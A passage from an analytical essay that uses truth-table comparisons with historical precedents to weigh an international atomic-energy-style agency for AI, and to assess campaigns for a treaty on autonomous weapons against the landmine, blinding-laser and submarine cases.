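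| Agreement on risk | lacking | some on misuse, little on scale or remedy | slightly |

The main change is in how the American government treats AI. This change doesn't move AI to a different row of Vermeer's table, because his four features describe the technology itself.

### Broader descriptions and more precedents

A researcher can always find a precedent for AI by describing AI in less detail. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) classifies AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. Under that description, its precedents include metallurgy, the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

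Describing cases more broadly means using fewer conditions, which merges rows in a truth table. If we drop barriers and physical assets from Vermeer's table, the remaining conditions, risk and dual use, make four combinations, three of which contain cases. AI is risky and has dual uses, so it now shares a row with two precedents, nuclear technology and encryption. These cases are contradictory, because controls mostly held for nuclear technology but failed for encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples vary in the same way. American restrictions on encryption ended, but terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped the FBI gain surveillance powers.

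Whether a description is too broad depends on the outcome. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity to predict how fast AI will change the economy. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AI users must also change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too. The inference rests on this need to reorganise, which AI and electricity plausibly share, although how much AI speeds up the reorganising is an open question.

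The same precedent is much less useful for predicting attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. In the 2025 essay, they also deny that any class of similar past events is useful for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their position is consistent because they think AI has good precedents for one outcome but none for the other.

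Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that AI shares every important feature with electricity. In a later guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that they want people to treat AI like any other powerful general-purpose technology, not to sort technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" ones. They expect AI to have unpredictable effects on society. They assume that established patterns apply unless there is specific evidence against them.

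Their critics reject that default. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens replies that AI may be very different from earlier technologies, and that people like the essay partly because they would like it to be true. To support this objection, critics need to name a distinguishing feature of AI and show that it changes the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's view that AI develops capabilities that create risks unknown even to its developers. But genetic engineering also involved poorly understood risks. Biologists in the 1970s paused their experiments because they did not yet understand the dangers, which included modified microbes that might cause cancer. Unknown risks alone therefore do not make AI unprecedented, though unknown risks in a product that millions of people already use might.

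Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads. Using several comparisons is reasonable because each precedent is matched to a particular question. His conclusion that history contains no true "singularity", a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working, is less well supported. He argues that societies absorbed every upheaval on his list, which includes the invention of writing, the printing press and the Black Death. A class that broad offers little help to somebody designing an agency. Because the list contains only events that societies survived, it also cannot show how likely survival was.

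He does propose ways to notice if AI leaves the familiar pattern, such as checking whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight and whether harm grows faster than oversight can reduce it. These tests are more useful than the list of upheavals because researchers can apply them to AI directly.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Altman's proposal is specific enough to examine step by step, and its precedent includes a failure as well as a success. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers a series of plans for international control that appeared between December 1945 and June 1946. One was the Baruch Plan, which *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) identifies as the first formal American proposal. The plan would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all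 dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA was established in 1957 with a more modest role, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

In Vermeer's coding, nuclear technology had the same four features throughout, but the politics changed between 1946 and 1957. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and a study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. By 1957 both countries had nuclear weapons, and the new International Atomic Energy Agency required much less of its members than the plan would have. So even if AI matched nuclear technology on all four features, we could not infer from that whether an agency for AI would work.

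Suppose the outcome is an agency that the main powers join and that slows the spread of dangerous AI. The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty together did something comparable for nuclear technology, so the inference starts from that case and changes each condition that differs for AI. The assumption that the outcome would still occur is easy to defend when a change adds a helpful condition and difficult to defend when it removes one.

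| Helpful condition | Nuclear technology | AI in late 2026 | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared danger that gives rivals a reason to cooperate | yes | yes, if the gravest warnings are right | none needed |
| Civilian benefits to offer members | yes | yes | none needed |
| High barriers to entry | yes | for leading models only | difficult for open-weight models |
| Physical material to inspect | yes | chips, but not copied weights | difficult for open-weight models |
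| Governments in charge of development | yes | no, companies lead | difficult |
| Broad agreement on the danger | yes, by most accounts | no | difficult |
| Technology stable enough for lasting rules | yes | no | difficult |
| An earlier agency to learn from | no | yes, the IAEA | easy |

The inference needs three difficult steps and one easy one for the most advanced models, and five difficult steps for open-weight models. King and Zeng measure distance as the share of conditions that differ. By this measure, the most advanced models are 0.5 from nuclear technology and open-weight models are 0.75 from it. If only Vermeer's four features are counted, the distances are 0 and 0.5. How good the precedent looks depends largely on which features are chosen, and an advocate and a critic of the agency could each pick a list that suits them.

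Several of the difficult steps may be easier than they look. One concerns the lack of agreement. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, disputes the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Creating the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade, and several of the people involved doubted that anyone could prevent the spread. If the IAEA's founders managed without full agreement, the lack of agreement is less of an obstacle for AI. Röhrlich also disputes that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. States negotiated that line and often fought over it, so the lack of a clear line in AI would not set it apart from nuclear technology.

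The role of private companies could also matter less than critics suppose. It is uncertain whether their involvement makes international governance harder or easier, since governments can regulate companies but often can't restrain one another. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists the International Civil Aviation Organization among earlier international responses to new technologies, and private companies build and fly most airliners. Aviation suggests that an international agency doesn't require state control of the technology, though it doesn't show that an AI agency would work.

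The pace of change is a harder problem. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but the regime still took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and at times military confrontation. It also relied on controlling enriched uranium, a bottleneck that is hard to avoid. With AI, they argue, each improvement in training methods or fall in hardware costs would weaken the controls, and governments would need increasingly intrusive powers to keep up.

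Researchers disagree about how well inspectors could verify an AI treaty by monitoring chips, as they monitor uranium under nuclear agreements. One work Hatz reviews argues that verification could become as manageable as it is for nuclear arms control if governments prepare the methods in advance and concentrate on hardware. Another favours controls on chips but warns that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that released model weights have no direct nuclear parallel. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that great powers may misjudge a rival's progress, as Americans did before the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and before the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap AI models.

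Vermeer's own version of the proposal avoids most of the difficult steps by making them conditions. He thinks an "IAEA for AI" might help if leading models resemble nuclear technology closely enough and if all parties agree on the need to reduce certain risks. The claim is defensible, but it depends heavily on the second condition, which is the one AI most clearly fails to meet. He usefully adds that the agency should assure countries that they can enjoy AI's benefits without building their own research infrastructure, much as the nuclear agency offered civilian technology. This precedent is mixed, because Vermeer believes that the American programme behind that offer probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

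### Lessons that need less similarity

Some critics would drop the comparison with nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that it raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, disagrees after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those works cover the early years of nuclear technology, international security, treaties and agencies, and domestic safety rules.

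Most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons that critics cite in her review are familiar. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow class of weapon. It is largely software, which inspectors would struggle to detect. Private companies develop most of it, and it changes fast and unpredictably. People also disagree about its risks. Critics of an IAEA for AI add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

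Hatz accepts these differences but replies that researchers use the analogy in ways that don't require close similarity. One use is to borrow concepts. During the Cold War, each superpower held back from attacking because the other could destroy it in return, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Some researchers have adapted this idea to AI, proposing that states would not seek dominance if rivals could sabotage their most important AI systems. Researchers also look to nuclear history for policy options. In 1946, serious people proposed that countries hand their most dangerous technology to an international body, which makes it harder to dismiss similar proposals for AI as unthinkable. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, draws a more modest option from arms control, in which rival powers begin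 with reciprocal steps to reduce risk.

Her reply works well for concepts and options because neither is a prediction. The idea of deterrence can help someone ask whether AI rivals would deter each other, even if the answer is no. Someone can also know that diplomats once considered international control without having to believe it would succeed.

The analogy also provides warnings. These are predictions, so they require the cases to be similar, but they can be safer than predictions of success. If a policy failed under favourable conditions, it should also fail when some of those conditions are missing, so assuming that it would fail is an easy counterfactual. Hatz cites a study by Ord, who found that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord infers that the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak even from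 an equally secure laboratory. The inference is fairly safe because a typical company is probably less secure than Los Alamos was in wartime.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is a less certain warning for AI. The plan had some advantages that AI lacks, including scarce materials to control and a recent demonstration of the danger, so on those grounds an equally ambitious plan for AI should do worse. But the Baruch Plan also faced the beginning of the Cold War and an American monopoly on the bomb. If today's rivals are more evenly matched, a plan for AI might avoid the objection that defeated the earlier one, so applying the warning to AI also requires a difficult counterfactual judgment.

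## Autonomous weapons compared with landmines and blinding lasers

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding each time to fire. Governments have been discussing rules for this military use of AI in Geneva since 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. Goose says in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that it was modeled on the campaigns that had won bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

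Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, in a protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 1997 many of them signed a separate treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaigns for these two bans with the campaign against autonomous weapons. They concluded that the organisers of the newer campaign were reusing some strategies that did not fit autonomous weapons.

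### Two bans and an open case

Rosert and Sauer did not draw a truth table, but their comparison provides most of the entries for one with four conditions:

- U: armies already use the weapon widely.
- V: it has visible victims.
- D: negotiators can define it as a distinct object.
- M: armies value it highly.

The outcome T is a binding treaty against the weapon.

| Weapon | U | V | D | M | Combination | Treaty (T) |
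|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, early 1990s | yes | yes | yes | yes | UVDM | yes |
| Blinding lasers, early 1990s | no | no | yes | no | uvDm | yes |
| Autonomous weapons, late 2026 | no | no | no | yes | uvdM | ? |

Some of these entries are debatable. Armies considered landmines indispensable until campaigners published studies showing that mines had little effect on how wars ended. Coding mines as having low value would therefore treat a result of the campaign as a starting condition. Lasers had many military uses, but blinding people was not an essential one. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) notes that weapons that temporarily dazzle soldiers can often do the same job.

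Autonomous weapons already exist. Rosert and Sauer mention the Harpy, a flying munition that finds and attacks its own targets. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that armies have not adopted such weapons on a large scale, although activists say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts.

Blinding lasers are the closer precedent because they differ from autonomous weapons in two conditions, D and M, while landmines differ in three, U, V and D. Both precedents were distinct objects, so neither shows what happens when negotiators cannot define a weapon as a distinct object.

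Rosert and Sauer also chose two successful campaigns as their precedents. A table without failures cannot show which conditions matter, because QCA software could delete every condition and return the result that governments ban any weapon. Crootof supplies some failures by comparing autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which governments tried to ban without success. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but the other naval powers refused. German submarines had recently sunk thousands of ships, and navies valued the weapon, so submarines belong in row UVDM with landmines. Since that row then contains both a success and a failure, these four conditions cannot fully explain why some bans succeed.

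### The assumption behind each prediction

Visible victims and a clear definition presumably help a ban, and high military value presumably hinders it. The effect of wide use is disputed. Crootof thinks governments give up a weapon more readily if their armed forces have not yet adopted it. Rosert and Sauer report that when diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, the weapons seemed futuristic and therefore less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage.

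| Prediction for autonomous weapons | Precedent | What changes | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Lasers, uvDm | harder to define, more valued | two difficult |
| Treaty | Landmines, UVDM | no visible victims, harder to define, not yet in wide use | two difficult, one disputed |
| No treaty | Submarines, UVDM | the same three changes | two easy, one disputed |

The prediction of failure depends on the safest assumptions about the four conditions. A ban on submarines failed even though they were easy to define and had killed many people, so a ban on a weapon without those advantages should fail too. But the submarine talks took place a century ago among a handful of naval powers, while the talks on autonomous weapons involve many more governments and campaigners.

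Campaigners can support some of the difficult steps in their argument by using each precedent to fill gaps in the other. Governments banned blinding lasers without any victims to point to, and the International Committee of the Red Cross instead used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The landmine ban shows that governments can prohibit a weapon even when armies value it. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defends this kind of borrowing on the grounds that no single precedent is a complete model but negotiators can adapt lessons from several.

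But the conditions may work together. Governments may have banned blinding lasers without waiting for victims because armies were giving up so little, while the harm to landmine victims may have overcome armies' reluctance to give up landmines. Autonomous weapons have high military value but no comparable body of visible victims, so a treaty could fail even if both precedents are sound.

### Why the old strategies may not fit

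Rosert and Sauer's main objection is that autonomous weapons are harder to define than landmines, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An operator can use more autonomy for one task than for another, and an autonomous drone may look the same as a remote-controlled one. Campaigners managed to stigmatize landmines partly because everyone could tell what was a landmine, and they would find it harder to stigmatize a function.

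Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury. Mines tear off limbs and lasers blind people, but a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it makes the weapons sound like science fiction and lets opponents call the talks premature.

The campaign's legal argument may also weaken over time. Landmines kill civilians and soldiers alike, and campaigners said the same of autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument implies the weapons are acceptable once they can tell civilians from soldiers. They would prefer campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, because better technology would not remove that objection.

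They also recommend that governments require meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever the weapon, instead of banning a class of weapons. This would largely avoid the problem of the missing condition D, because negotiators would not have to list the objects they were banning. But they would still have to agree on how much control is enough, and inspectors would still struggle to check it. In a later article, *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer calls a binding obligation of this kind difficult but feasible.

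Rosert and Sauer think some methods from the old campaigns also work for autonomous weapons: raising public awareness, supplying expertise and building coalitions. They acknowledge that their comparison cannot show how much each part of a strategy matters or which combinations are sufficient for success.

### The campaigners' reply

In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argued for using the laser protocol as a model for autonomous weapons. It found the same concerns in the debates over both weapons: public revulsion, danger to civilians, cheap weapons spreading to terrorists and dictators, unclear law, and a fear that a ban would hold back useful technology. That fear proved unfounded for lasers, since the protocol forbids only those designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies still use others to guide weapons.

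That wording is useful evidence for defining autonomous weapons because it separates forbidden lasers from permitted ones by what their designers intended. Governments have therefore already banned part of a broad technology based on its purpose. The comparison is imperfect because a laser's intended purpose is fixed at the design stage, whereas an operator may be able to switch a weapon's autonomy on and off.

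Human Rights Watch also suggests that armies can change their minds about a weapon's value. Experts had predicted that rich countries would lose their monopoly on blinding lasers within 20 or 30 years, and that each laser would eventually cost no more than a rifle. These predictions helped persuade armies that they would be safer if nobody had the lasers. The same reasoning could apply to cheap autonomous drones, though an army gives up more by renouncing a weapon that reacts faster than any human can.

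The memorandum admits that autonomous weapons are a broad class and could transform warfare, and says that these differences make a ban more urgent. Crootof replies that the memorandum never considers how the differences affect governments' willingness to accept a ban. The objection is fair, because a weapon's potential to transform warfare strengthens the case for banning it but also makes armies less willing to give it up. Crootof lists twelve conditions that favour bans, drawn partly from a similar study by Sean Watts, and thinks that only public campaigning clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons and that the others are unfavourable, inconclusive or irrelevant.

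A different reply concerns the forum, the CCW, where governments decide by consensus and a single country can block a proposal. The landmine campaign left the CCW after one disappointing conference, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* recalls, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two cycles lasting ten years. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urges governments to leave the forum. It attributes the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons to negotiations in which countries shared a goal, set deadlines, included outside groups and could take votes.

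Adding a fifth condition, N, for negotiations in which willing countries can outvote the rest, would explain why landmines and submarines had different outcomes. N was present for landmines but absent for submarines and lasers. Armies valued lasers less, however, so the formula N + m → T fits all three cases. On this account, a treaty on autonomous weapons would fail in Geneva, as the submarine ban failed in Washington, but could succeed elsewhere.

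In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against moving negotiations out of the CCW. They thought the campaign had too few supporters and no leading government like Canada, which had championed the landmine treaty. They preferred to stay and challenge the CCW's consensus rule, which the convention's text does not require. The formula has a related weakness, because countries start a separate process when many of them already want a treaty. N may therefore partly reflect support that would have produced a treaty anyway.

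A treaty among willing countries can also leave out the most important ones. China, India and Russia did not take part in the landmine negotiations, and the United States tried to weaken the text. If success means a treaty that the leading military powers join, the landmine case counts as a failure and no longer conflicts with the submarine case. Countries that join may also leave. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, and that Ukraine suspended it, all citing national security. The guide also gives reasons not to dismiss the treaty, including that 94 of its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

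### Where the Geneva talks stand

A group of government experts has been working on autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017. Its most recent mandate was to formulate elements of an agreement by consensus "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the rules would be binding.

The group, known as the GGE on LAWS, made some progress on the definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. If an agreed description is enough for condition D, autonomous weapons move to uvDM and differ from lasers only in military value. But a description based on what a weapon can do doesn't help an inspector recognise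 one from the outside.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the experts' report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and called the November review conference the decisive moment. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations but did not succeed. ABC News reports that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while campaigners complained of two more years of delay.

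The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar count from midway through the conference. When Rosert and Sauer wrote, only 30 countries supported the campaign's call for a ban. They relied on a 1998 estimate by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink that a new norm spreads quickly only after about a third of all countries, including influential ones, support it. The campaign has now passed that number, which weakens Rosert and Sauer's case against leaving the CCW, but it has not won over the countries that lead in developing the weapons.

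### What would fill the empty row

A binding treaty adopted by 2028 would fill the row uvdM with a success, if the weapons still belonged to that row. A failure is harder to date. The landmine campaigners lost at a CCW conference shortly before they won in Ottawa, so one bad conference does not mean a campaign has failed. A voluntary code would count as a failure under the definition used here, but only if governments treated it as final. Another extension would leave the row empty.

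Suppose the talks end without a treaty. Leaving submarines aside, three formulas then fit landmines, lasers and autonomous weapons, and none of them contains a redundant letter:

| Formula for a treaty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | Governments can ban weapons that they can define as distinct objects. |
| U + m | They can ban weapons that are widely used or that armies do not value highly. |
| V + m | They can ban weapons that have visible victims or that armies do not value highly. |

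The choice among the three formulas would matter to campaigners planning their next attempt. If autonomous weapons came into wide use and their victims became visible, the weapons would move to the row UVdM. If the formulas are read as full explanations, V + m and U + m predict a treaty there, but D predicts another failure. Only D gives campaigners a reason to work on the definition first. Adding submarines would not help to choose among the formulas, because submarines share a row with landmines and contradict all three. A failed campaign would not show whether the consensus rule caused the failure, since the same weapon might have won a treaty in a forum that took votes.

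If governments adopt a binding treaty, none of the three formulas will be a full explanation, because governments will have banned a valued weapon that was hard to define and had neither wide use nor visible victims. This would show that none of the four favourable conditions suggested by Rosert and Sauer's comparison is necessary for a treaty, but it would not show which conditions are. All three campaigns had the support of Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and some sympathetic governments, and any of these might have been essential. Something new, such as the argument from human dignity or a fear of cheap drones, might also have been essential. Researchers would need further cases to distinguish between these explanations, including campaigns that had the same support and lost.
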